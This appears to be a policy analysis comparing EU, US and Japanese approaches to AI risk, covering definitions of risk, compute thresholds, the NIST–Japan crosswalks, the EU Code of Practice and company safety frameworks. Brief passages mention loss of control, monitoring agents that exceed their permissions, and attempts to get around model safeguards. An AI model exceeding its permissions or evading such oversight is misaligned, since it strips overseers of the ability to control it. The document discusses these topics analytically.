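The only real difference is in the last column. Harm is always bad, but the consequences in the AI RMF can also be good. In *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全*, 大岩 (2026), a researcher at Japan's national institute AIST, traces these two meanings of "risk" to different professions. Mechanical and electrical engineers use the word for expected damage, while people in finance use it for uncertainty, including the chance of a gain. The Japanese guidelines define risk by hazards, but they also tell companies to maximise the benefits of AI and warn that too many precautions could discourage its use. In the European definition, benefits are not part of the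 risk, though an assessor can still consider them when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

Japan and the EU also differ on whose risks count. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is not meant for risks that organisations themselves face. Japan's guidelines include these, warning companies that they could lose business if the public finds their precautions inadequate. A company that records lawsuits and bad publicity in the same risk register as injuries to users would have to separate the two kinds of risk before using the register in Europe.

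None of the three definitions specifies how to combine the two quantities. In the engineering version that 大岩 describes, the assessor multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of €1 billion in damage then scores the same as a certain loss of €1 million. This works for machines with long failure records. Nobody has such a record for biological attacks planned with the help of AI, and there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of being unfairly rejected by an employer, so two competent assessors could use the same formula and get very different results.

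### The harms behind the formula

The three jurisdictions agree most about physical harm. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, one of the crosswalks between Japan and the United States, gives the American definition of a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The Japanese guidelines also protect lives, bodies, property and the environment, as well as people's minds. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) similarly includes psychological and economic risks among the societal risks of AI.

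The EU goes further by treating a breach of rights as a harm in itself. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically hurt. Japan's approach is voluntary, but it resembles the EU's on this point. Under the heading of safety in its guidelines, Japan asks companies to keep AI under human control in light of the "severity and possibility of rights violations".

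### Products, models and national security

Much of the confusion in comparisons of AI rules comes from treating three different kinds of assessment as one.

A product assessment covers a particular use. The same software can be harmless for sorting holiday photos but dangerous for identifying suspects, so the assessor needs to know who will use it, on whom and for what.

Because a general-purpose model can be used in many ways, the assessor examines what it can do, including things its developer never intended, and how far harm could spread through the many products built on it.

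National security assessors start by asking whether a hostile state or terrorist group could use the model to do something it could not do otherwise, or whether a foreign model could be used against the country. Some of the evidence is secret, and the answer can depend on what the adversary already has.

One chatbot could need all three assessments, and a good result in one is weak evidence of how it will do in the others. For example, a model that reliably refuses to help hackers may still rank job applicants unfairly.

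#### The EU's two lists

For products, the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising people by their faces
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, including recruitment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Safety components of regulated products are high-risk too, but the European Parliament and Council narrowed that category in July 2026. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency are generally outside the category, unless their failure would endanger people. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, regardless of the result of any risk assessment.

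For general-purpose models, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on the model. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Providers must also look for others. The European Commission also counts risks to fundamental rights as systemic.

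#### The American focus on security

CAISI works mainly on the third kind of assessment, prioritising cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. J-AISI's 2024 status report, published in February 2025, noted that the American idea of AI safety extended to national security, so this focus predates CAISI's current name. The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Office can examine whether a model on the market would help a terrorist build a weapon, because the definition of systemic risk includes public security, but its remit does not cover how a member state's intelligence service uses the same model.

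The United States also has a much broader list in the AI RMF, written by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It covers privacy, fairness and harmful bias as well as safety and security. "The American view of AI risk" can therefore mean a short list of security threats or a longer list that includes social harms, depending on the NIST document.

#### J-AISI's eleven perspectives

Japan's list is the broadest of those used for testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), its guide to evaluating AI safety, sets out ten perspectives for systems built on large language models:

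- control of harmful output
- prevention of misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

The July 2026 edition added an eleventh, observation and control, for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Observation means monitoring an agent continuously to notice, for example, when it exceeds its permissions, and control means being able to stop or correct it.

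In the guide's example test for harmful output, an evaluator asks for information that could be used in cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN weapons and checks that the system refuses. For misinformation, the evaluator can ask different systems the same factual question and check whether their answers agree. One fairness test is to ask questions whose answers should not depend on a person's attributes and check whether they do. The guide's fairness perspective also covers whether the output is grammatical and easy to read, though few people in Brussels or Washington would classify that as fairness.

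J-AISI mainly considers effects on a system's users and on the networks, databases and services the system can reach. In its guide, J-AISI calls wider effects on society important but says methods for evaluating them are still under discussion. This limits the guide's overlap with the EU's systemic risks, which by definition involve society-wide harm.

| Harm | EU | United States | Japan (J-AISI's guide) |
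|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Systemic risk | CAISI priority | Tested as harmful output |
| CBRN weapons | Systemic risk | CAISI priority for biological and chemical weapons | Tested as harmful output |
| Loss of control | Systemic risk | Not among CAISI's stated priorities | Observation and control of agents |
| Manipulation and misinformation | Harmful manipulation is a systemic risk; some practices banned | Not among CAISI's stated priorities | Separate perspective |
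| Discrimination | Central to the rules on high-risk uses | In the AI RMF, outside CAISI's focus | Separate perspective |
| Privacy | A fundamental right | In the AI RMF, outside CAISI's focus | Separate perspective |

The three jurisdictions agree most clearly that cyberattacks and weapons are risks. Japan and the EU also share an interest in more ordinary harms. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists both among the nine participants in a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The list does not include the United States.

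### What brings a model under a rule

Even where two jurisdictions worry about the same harm, their rules may cover different models. The EU and California both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. For an ordinary language model it is roughly:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, then performs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the ones it uses count.

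PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Under the formula, six times the product of these numbers gives 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the figure in the guidelines. That is below 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language or images as general-purpose.

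The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. As the European Commission (2025) explains in the same guidelines, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is more than three times the EU threshold but only about a third of California's, which is 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to assess systemic risks for the EU, but California's frontier law would not cover the model. It would need about 42 trillion training tokens to exceed California's threshold. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the article containing the EU threshold unchanged.

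Training compute is a convenient trigger because it is easy to estimate before a model is finished, but it is only a proxy for capability. The EU AI Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission acknowledges that this group may change over time. The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, however, stays fixed until it is amended. As developers train larger models, it will catch more that are no longer near the frontier, while a small model with very good training data could be dangerous and still fall below it.

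The EU has ways to correct for models that its threshold misclassifies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not present systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

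The US federal government assesses capability directly, using the NSA's classified measure of cyber abilities. This avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but developers cannot work out in advance whether their models are above or below the cutoff.

Japan has no numerical threshold for private developers. Its guidelines define an "advanced AI system" as one of the most advanced AI systems, including cutting-edge foundation models, and recommend that every business match its precautions to the risk. Government bodies have something closer to a threshold in a procurement guideline approved in June 2026, which covers their high-risk uses of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*.

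| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A use on the high-risk list | Product rules, from December 2027 |
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties also require revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and reports |
| US federal government | Classified assessment of cyber abilities | Voluntary early access for the government |
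| Japan | None for private developers | Voluntary guidelines for all businesses |

### Two test cases

#### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It runs on a modest model, far below either compute threshold.

The EU classes a tool that shortlists job applicants as high-risk because of its use, regardless of the model's size. From December 2027, the provider will have to manage the tool's risks, including discrimination. In the US, CAISI has no reason to examine it because an unfair shortlist does not threaten national security. A company that follows the AI RMF would check the tool for harmful bias, but the framework is voluntary. Ordinary employment law still forbids some discrimination in all three jurisdictions.

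American officials have treated such tools as risky before. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a 2024 White House memorandum, since replaced, that told federal agencies to assess "rights-impacting" systems, including those used in employment decisions. The memorandum applied only to the government's own AI, but the category was similar to one European regulators use.

In Japan the tool falls under at least two of J-AISI's perspectives, fairness and high-risk use. The guide suggests the EU AI Act as one reference for deciding which uses are high-risk, and tells evaluators to consider local law and the field concerned. A Japanese company could therefore reach the European classification by following voluntary Japanese guidance, which is a modest kind of alignment that needed no negotiation.

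#### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer with revenue in the billions trains a frontier model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them.

In this case, every regime identifies a risk. The model is above both the EU's and California's thresholds, and cyber offence is one of the four systemic risks in the EU's Code. CAISI and the NSA want to test this kind of model. J-AISI's guide covers it under harmful output and, if it works as an agent, also under observation and control.

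The jurisdictions' tests measure different things. J-AISI's sample test for harmful output checks whether a system refuses a dangerous request. The EU and the US federal government also want to know what the model could do if it did not refuse. A very capable model with good safeguards might pass the Japanese test and still seriously concern the EU and the US, because someone could steal it or find a way around its safeguards. Japan can close this gap more easily than most, since it would need a new test rather than a new law, and the AI Basic Plan already calls for J-AISI to evaluate models technically.

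The case also shows why a wider meaning of risk can be useful. Defenders need the same ability to find flaws so that they can fix them first, which is why the US order provides for early access. An assessment that counted only possible harm would leave out this benefit, which the government also has to consider.

### Can technical work settle differences over rights?

Some people object that these gaps reflect values, so better tests will never close them. The documents themselves contain good evidence for this. The AI RMF, as quoted in the crosswalk, says that perceptions of fairness "differ among cultures". Japan's guidelines accept that some biases are unavoidable and ask each company to judge whether they are tolerable, with respect for human rights and diverse cultures. The EU treats much of the same subject as a matter of law. Its July 2026 amendments called detecting and correcting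 bias a "substantial public interest" and allowed more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary for that purpose.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) likewise contrasts a European approach based on rights with an American one based on markets. It covers documents only up to 2024 and leaves out Japan, so it is weak evidence about the present disagreement.

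An example shows how far the objection is right. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 30 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, a perfectly accurate tool selects those 50 people. The tool is fair by one common measure, because it treats every qualified person alike, but unfair by another, because it selects 30 percent of the men and only 20 percent of the women. Equalising the two rates would mean rejecting qualified men or accepting unqualified women. Testing cannot show which measure a society should prefer, and the choice may depend on why fewer of the women were qualified.

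But testers in all three jurisdictions could use the same applicants, count the same way and report both measures. Each government would then decide what difference to accept, much as European authorities make their own decisions using Japanese safety data on chemicals.

Current policy also isn't necessarily a fixed national value, which weakens the objection. The US position on bias has changed with its presidents, as the 2025 plan to remove references to diversity from the AI RMF shows, and it could change again. Such a change would be much harder for the EU because its Charter of Fundamental Rights binds its lawmakers. A European negotiator therefore cannot give up non-discrimination in return for a common rule on AI.

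The objection has much less force for cyberattacks and weapons, since every government in this comparison wants to prevent outsiders from shutting down its hospitals. Harmonisation could start with these risks without agreement on fairness, but it would cover only part of what the EU requires, even for frontier models. The AI Office could accept an American cyber evaluation as evidence, but it would still have to ask the developer about fundamental rights, which CAISI's security work does not cover.

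## How the three frameworks assess and reduce risk

After a company has decided which harms to look for, it needs a procedure for finding them, reducing them and deciding whether to go ahead. NIST's AI RMF, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice each lay one out. Most of the steps are similar in all three. They differ mainly in how much a company has to show to others and in what it must do if too much risk remains.

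The three texts also have different audiences. Any organisation can apply the AI RMF to any kind of AI, and the Japanese ministries' guidelines are for every business that develops, provides or uses AI. The Code's chapter is only for the few companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### The AI RMF

NIST divides the work of assessing and reducing risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks these down into 72 outcomes for an organisation to achieve. The organisation might be, for example, a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans.

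The Govern function comes first and is ongoing. The bank's managers decide who is responsible for the chatbot, write policies, train staff and settle how much risk the bank will tolerate.

To map the risks, the project team describes what the chatbot is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and which parts come from outside suppliers. By the end of this step, the team should know enough to make a first decision on whether to continue.

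The team then chooses metrics to measure the risks, starting with the most serious. It tests the chatbot and keeps tracking it after launch. It also records the risks it can't measure, so that nobody assumes they don't exist.

Finally, the bank manages the risks it has found. It ranks them and decides whether to mitigate each one, transfer it (through insurance, for instance), avoid it by dropping a feature, or accept it. The bank also documents any remaining risk and plans how to switch the chatbot off.

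NIST leaves nearly all of the substance to the organisation. For example, one outcome under "measure" is that the organisation evaluates and documents its system's security and resilience, but NIST specifies neither a test nor a passing score. In July 2024, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI, which also only makes suggestions. It covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than 200 actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026).

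NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised and that the White House wants references to misinformation, diversity and climate change removed.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's ministries published version 1.2 of their guidelines on 31 March 2026. It was still the latest version in August, according to the law firm newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). The newsletter also reports that the Cabinet adopted a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, in which it promised to review Japan's AI rules constantly, so the guidelines may change soon.

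MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) start from ten principles. Seven are for each business to carry out itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, which businesses pursue together with the rest of society, are education, fair competition and innovation.

The ministries divide the work among three roles. A developer builds and trains AI models and systems, a provider puts them into a product or service, and a business user uses that product or service at work. One company can have more than one role. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI privately or companies that only supply data. The table gives some of the duties listed in the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026).

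| Role | Safety | Security | Information for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Considers how the AI would perform in unexpected conditions and how to minimise the risks | Builds in protection and follows new methods of attack | Tells providers about foreseeable risks and possible changes in output quality |
| Provider | Stays within the developer's intended uses and checks periodically that customers use the service properly | Builds in protection and deals with vulnerabilities | Tells users about risks, failures and incidents |
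| Business user | Stays within the provider's intended uses and checks outputs before relying on them | Follows the provider's security instructions | Tells the people concerned when AI output informs a business decision |

Each business also runs a management cycle. It analyses the risks and benefits, decides whether to go ahead, sets goals, designs a system to meet them, operates it and evaluates the results. It then repeats the cycle, because the technology or the law may have changed. It can respond to a risk in the same four ways as in the AI RMF.

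For version 1.2, the ministries added material on AI agents and on physical AI, such as robots. They also reorganised the risks, as the law firm Oh-Ebashi noted in its *Oh-Ebashi Newsletter* (2026). The ministries did this because advisers thought companies would plan better with concrete examples of risks and countermeasures, according to their briefing on the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). The appendices now link each example of a risk to the relevant principles and possible countermeasures. They also contain a checklist and a worksheet, but the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) tells companies to use only the worksheet items they need. This is sensible advice for a small business, but completed worksheets from two companies may have little in common, so a foreign regulator could not infer anything specific from the fact that a company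 had completed one.

Developers of the most advanced systems have the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct to follow as well.

### The Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, of which the one on safety and security is the longest. A company that signs it first writes a safety and security framework, a standing document explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It then takes each model through a cycle:

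1. It identifies risks. The four that the Code names are always included, and the company searches for others. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.
2. It analyses them, using tests of the model together with outside information such as incident records and expert interviews. From this it estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability, a score or a description in words.
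3. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has set for itself. These are usually tiers of risk, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier has to be above the model's present level, so that the company has thought about the next step before reaching it. The company also leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss things and users may find ways to get more out of a model after release.
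4. It mitigates. Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring use and giving access to a few customers first. Security mitigations protect the model itself from thieves, including the company's own staff.
5. It decides whether to proceed, which it may do only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and assesses the risks again, or it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model.

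The cycle starts during development, when the company runs lighter tests at points it set in advance, and continues after release. The company must also send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office.

The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Japanese companies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must show the AI Office in some other way that it assesses and mitigates systemic risks.

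The Japanese and European texts use "provider" for different companies, so the duties they give to "providers" are not directly comparable. In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Japan calls that company a developer and uses "provider" for a business further down the supply chain. A Tokyo software house that builds a customer-service product on an American model is a provider in Japan, with safety duties of its own, but would normally have none under the Code's safety chapter.

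### The Japan–US crosswalks

Japanese and American officials have compared their texts twice, publishing a crosswalk of terms in April 2024 and a crosswalk of concepts that September. They began the work in January 2024, a month before J-AISI opened.

The April crosswalk pairs the characteristics of trustworthy AI in the AI RMF with the nearest Japanese definitions. Some pairs in NIST's published table match closely and others quite loosely. The last column is a judgement on the wording and is not part of the crosswalk.

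| Term | AI RMF | AI Guidelines for Business | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeps its level of performance in a variety of circumstances | The same, and avoids badly wrong decisions about unrelated events | Close |
| Security | Protects confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access | Maintains the same three through measures reasonable for current technology | Close |
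| Transparency | How far information about the system reaches the people who interact with it | Businesses give stakeholders appropriate information, within reason, and keep the system verifiable | Partial |
| Reliability | Performs as required without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | Works satisfactorily for the requirements, including accuracy | Loose |
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true values | Works satisfactorily for the requirements | Loose |

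The officials found no Japanese definition of the American terms validation, explainability, interpretability and privacy, and no clear mention of resilience. The AI RMF, in turn, does not define the Japanese principles of human-centricity, education, fair competition and innovation. Accountability has a Japanese definition, but the table gives no American one. A framework can address a subject without defining it. Privacy, for instance, is one of the ten Japanese principles.

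NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, released in September, is longer and covers 39 topics from the playbook that accompanies the AI RMF. For each topic, the officials listed the linked American outcomes, and Japan identified the relevant passages of its guidelines. A final column compares the two, and it reads "No differences noted" for 33 topics.

The other six are more informative:

- Both texts recognise attacks on AI systems as a risk, but NIST also recommends red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.
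- Both cover monitoring after deployment, and the Japanese text adds incentives for people to report problems.
- On retiring a system, NIST deals with shutting it down safely, while Japan concentrates on what to tell stakeholders afterwards.
- Both mention drift, the gradual decline that sets in when the world no longer resembles the training data, but only NIST stresses regular monitoring to catch it.
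- Both want diverse people involved in managing risk, and NIST also wants them to come from different disciplines.
- For models that a company gets ready-trained from someone else, NIST lists worries from bias to scientific validity, and Japan goes into more detail on security, such as finding and removing poisoned data.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) closed the red-teaming gap the same month by publishing its own red-teaming guide. It says it built this guide and its evaluation guide on the crosswalk work. The two guides are probably the most useful result of that work.

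#### What "No differences noted" means

In the April crosswalk, the officials found no Japanese definition of explainability, interpretability, privacy or resilience, but in the September crosswalk they noted no differences on any of them. These findings can both be true because, according to a footnote to the September table, noting no differences means only that no major conceptual difference was identified, and differences may still exist. The two governments are concerned about the same subjects, but the crosswalks do not establish that they want the same thing done about them.

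At least one entry also looks like a mistake. For the topic "secure and resilient", the table cites only one passage from the main body of the Japanese guidelines, the principle on education and literacy. The security principle is listed under "risky emergent behaviour" instead. A compliance officer who relied on the table alone would be misled.

Even when a table correctly matches terms such as "accuracy" across frameworks, it shows little about the evidence each framework requires. Suppose an AI system reads 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly and the hospital required 85. The system is accurate in the Japanese sense because it meets the requirement, and a certificate stating that it passed would be reasonable proof. An American evaluator would learn almost nothing from that certificate, because accuracy in the AI RMF means closeness to the truth, and would want the score and details of the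 test. The score alone would not establish accuracy in the Japanese sense unless the reader also knew the requirement. A file with the score, the test and the requirement would work in both countries.

"Risk assessment" is another of the 33 topics. The American passages include choosing ways to measure the most significant risks. The Japanese passages include a goal that managers understand the benefits and risks of their AI and keep that understanding up to date. Managers could meet this goal without measuring anything, for example through a well-written memo to the board.

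The crosswalks showed that the Japanese guidelines cover every large subject in the AI RMF. J-AISI has said that the crosswalks confirmed interoperability between Japan and the United States on AI risk management, but they did not confirm it, at least for evidence, because nobody tried a real company's file under both frameworks. The overlap in subjects makes such a trial worth running.

J-AISI also hopes to use the AI RMF as a hub. Other countries have made crosswalks to it, so Japan could compare its guidelines with, say, Singapore's through the American text. This saves work, but differences in meaning add up. If Japan's "accuracy" only roughly matches the American term, and the American term only roughly matches a third country's, Japan and that country may mean quite different things. The Japanese translation of the AI RMF that J-AISI published in July 2024 is more reliable, because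 J-AISI checked it with the US Commerce and State departments to establish a shared interpretation.

Both crosswalks are becoming outdated because they compare the AI RMF with the first version of the Japanese guidelines, which did not yet include the additions on AI agents and robots. NIST's revision will probably create new gaps between the two frameworks, because Japan's human-centric principle covers disinformation, diversity and environmental sustainability, which are close to the three subjects that NIST has been ordered to remove.

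### Links to international standards and to Europe

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists about a dozen comparisons of other documents with the AI RMF, but NIST wrote only a few of them. In August 2025, the American standards committee INCITS/AI supplied comparisons with two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing AI's effects on people and society. Microsoft supplied the comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The list also includes comparisons involving Singapore and South Korea. NIST's staff check that each submission represents the AI RMF accurately, but listing a comparison does not mean that NIST endorses the other document.

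Crosswalks to international standards are more promising in one way than the crosswalk between Japan and the United States, because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, whereas nobody certifies compliance with the AI RMF. If companies in all three jurisdictions used the same standard, they would have at least an auditor's report in common. But the certificate shows only that a company has a working process for managing AI, and a company with an excellent process can still build a dangerous model.

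Dhiman's 2026 paper tries to join ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act in a single taxonomy. He argues that ordinary crosswalks miss three differences that better wording cannot remove. First, the Act is binding law, the AI RMF is voluntary guidance and the ISO standard is a voluntary basis for certification. Second, the Act governs AI systems and the companies responsible for them, the AI RMF covers the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard covers the organisation as a whole. Third, the frameworks identify risk in different ways. Under the Act, a system is often high-risk because its use is on a list, while a company using the AI RMF measures risk in context.

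Dhiman's solution is a single register of controls (the company's safeguards and procedures), sorted into eight subjects such as data quality, human oversight and security. Each control is linked to the clause, outcome or article it serves and to the evidence. A bank could then give the same bias evaluation of its credit-scoring system to the ISO auditor and its own risk team, and include it in the file for the EU. If the bank measures a low risk but the system is high-risk under the Act, the register keeps both results. Dhiman insists that they should not be averaged.

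This design is better than a two-column table because it starts from the evidence. Its sole author says it still needs testing in the field, and it was made more for products than for frontier models. It groups general-purpose AI with supply chains in one of its eight subjects, and the texts it links do not include the Code of Practice.

No official crosswalk appears to link the Code to the Japanese or American texts. The only EU entry on NIST's list dates from January 2023, two and a half years before the Code existed, and covers the AI Act as then proposed. Japan's official table, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *別添9.海外ガイドライン等の参照先* (2026), shows where the guidelines draw on ten foreign and international documents. From the AI Act, it cites two of the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) and the list of high-risk uses, along with a press release about the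 Act. It does not cite the Code, although the Code had been public for eight months. The EU and the United States agreed a joint glossary of AI terms in 2023 and extended it in April 2024, also before the Code existed.

The EU's procedure is the most detailed of the three and the only one with legal force, but no government has mapped it to the other two. Doing so would not be hard, since J-AISI and NIST produced their two tables comparing the Japanese and US frameworks in about nine months, while J-AISI was still being set up.

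### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

No mitigation removes a risk completely, so someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In all three frameworks the company makes this judgement first, which leaves the question of whether anyone can overrule it.

NIST's AI RMF does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. When a system is causing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks, the framework advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying it until they can manage the risk, but nobody checks whether they follow this advice.

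In Japan, each business decides whether to go ahead. The aim is to keep risks at levels "acceptable to stakeholders". Under MIC and METI's definition, stakeholders can include outsiders whom the AI affects. This aim is more demanding than the American one because a company's own acceptance of a risk is not enough. The ministries encourage companies to consult stakeholders, but they do not explain what should happen if customers find a risk acceptable and the people exposed to it do not.

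Signatories of the Code also write their own acceptance criteria, but they have to justify them to the AI Office. If the office is not satisfied, it can overrule them using its powers under the AI Act. The EU is therefore the only one of the three jurisdictions where a public body makes the final decision, subject to the courts, on whether a general-purpose model's remaining risk is acceptable. Those powers are so new that it is still unclear how strict the office will be.

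None of the three frameworks contains a numerical limit on risk. The EU's compute threshold only determines which models need an assessment. Other industries do have such limits. Airliner designers, for example, work to a target of no more than about one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours.

A numerical risk limit would make decisions much easier to compare across borders. If the EU and Japan both accepted a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a given disaster, each could check the other's calculations. But AI developers lack the kind of failure records that aircraft engineers have, so a company that wanted to release its model could probably find assumptions that put the estimated risk under the limit. For now, agreeing on tiers of capability seems more realistic, because testers can at least observe what a model does.

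The September crosswalk notes no differences on 33 topics, including "risk tolerance". The Japanese passage it cites for this topic is about setting a company's goals for AI governance. The match is fair because both governments let companies decide how much risk to accept.

### The companies' own frameworks

Governments have not agreed on what level of risk is acceptable, but developers have come somewhat closer. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. The original sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from South Korea, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Japan.

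Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The Code follows the same pattern but is more detailed, and a regulator reads the result. California's law also relies on a published framework, so a company such as OpenAI or Google can use much the same document to meet its Seoul promise, the Code and California's law. This is the nearest thing to a common layer, and it exists mostly because EU and California lawmakers borrowed from what the companies were already doing.

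The frameworks use similar headings but set different thresholds under them, as the versions from early 2025 show for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" level covered a model that could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was a model that cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic was studying cyber capabilities but had no formal threshold for them. The three companies could therefore have reached different conclusions from the same test result while each followed its own rules.

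Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, because one company's restraint achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere. But a government can hardly treat a threshold as a common standard if the company can change it in response to a competitor.

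The Code reduces both problems for its signatories, each of which must set acceptance criteria for cyber offence and give the AI Office reasons for any changes. Companies face no equivalent pressure in Japan. American models are widely used there, so Japanese users benefit indirectly from frameworks that American companies wrote with EU and Californian rules in mind, but J-AISI has no formal role in assessing those frameworks.

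### One finding in three procedures

The frontier model from the previous section can find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Suppose the developer's testers let it work alone on widely used server software, and it produces a working attack in 6 of 20 attempts. The model has not been released.

In the Japanese guidelines, this result belongs under safety, which includes preventing harm from improper use, and the appendices give misuse as an example of a risk. On the American side, it fits best in NIST's profile for generative AI, where one of the risk areas covers models that make hacking easier. It doesn't belong under "security", although that term is one of the closest matches in the crosswalk, because both texts use it to mean protecting an AI system from attackers, and this result concerns attacks by an AI. NIST is also drafting a profile on AI and cybersecurity.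 According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, it covers defending against hostile uses of AI, so it would be more useful to the owners of the servers than to a developer deciding on a release.

| Step | AI RMF | AI Guidelines for Business | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | The team records the possible misuse and who could suffer from it | The developer includes it in its risk analysis | Cyber offence is on the list already; the company writes attack scenarios |
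| Analyse | The team picks a metric, such as successful attacks per attempt | The developer judges impact and probability by its own method | The company combines the tests with outside information and estimates likelihood and severity |
| Judge | Against the organisation's own risk tolerance | Against what stakeholders would accept | Against tiers set in advance, with a safety margin |
| Reduce | Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept | The same four responses | Safety and security mitigations, until the risk is acceptable |
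| If the risk stays too high | NIST advises stopping | The company decides for itself | The company may not release the model |
| Who hears of it | Whoever the company chooses | Providers and other stakeholders, as appropriate | The AI Office |

In practice, the developer would probably take much the same steps in all three places. It would train the model to refuse requests for attacks, watch for customers who try to get around this, guard the model against theft, and perhaps give security teams early access so they could fix the flaws. It would then test again. Suppose outsiders trying to defeat the safeguards now get a working attack in 1 of 200 attempts.

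Under the AI RMF, the developer can accept that result, document its reasons and release the model. No federal rule requires more, although the government may want early access under the voluntary arrangement of June 2026. A developer that counts as large under Californian law must also follow its own published framework.

Under the Japanese guidelines, the developer can also release the model, and should tell the companies that build on it about the remaining risk. Those companies should then take their own measures, such as checking periodically that customers use the service properly. The other two frameworks are less clear about what happens after other companies build on the model, when much of the misuse would occur.

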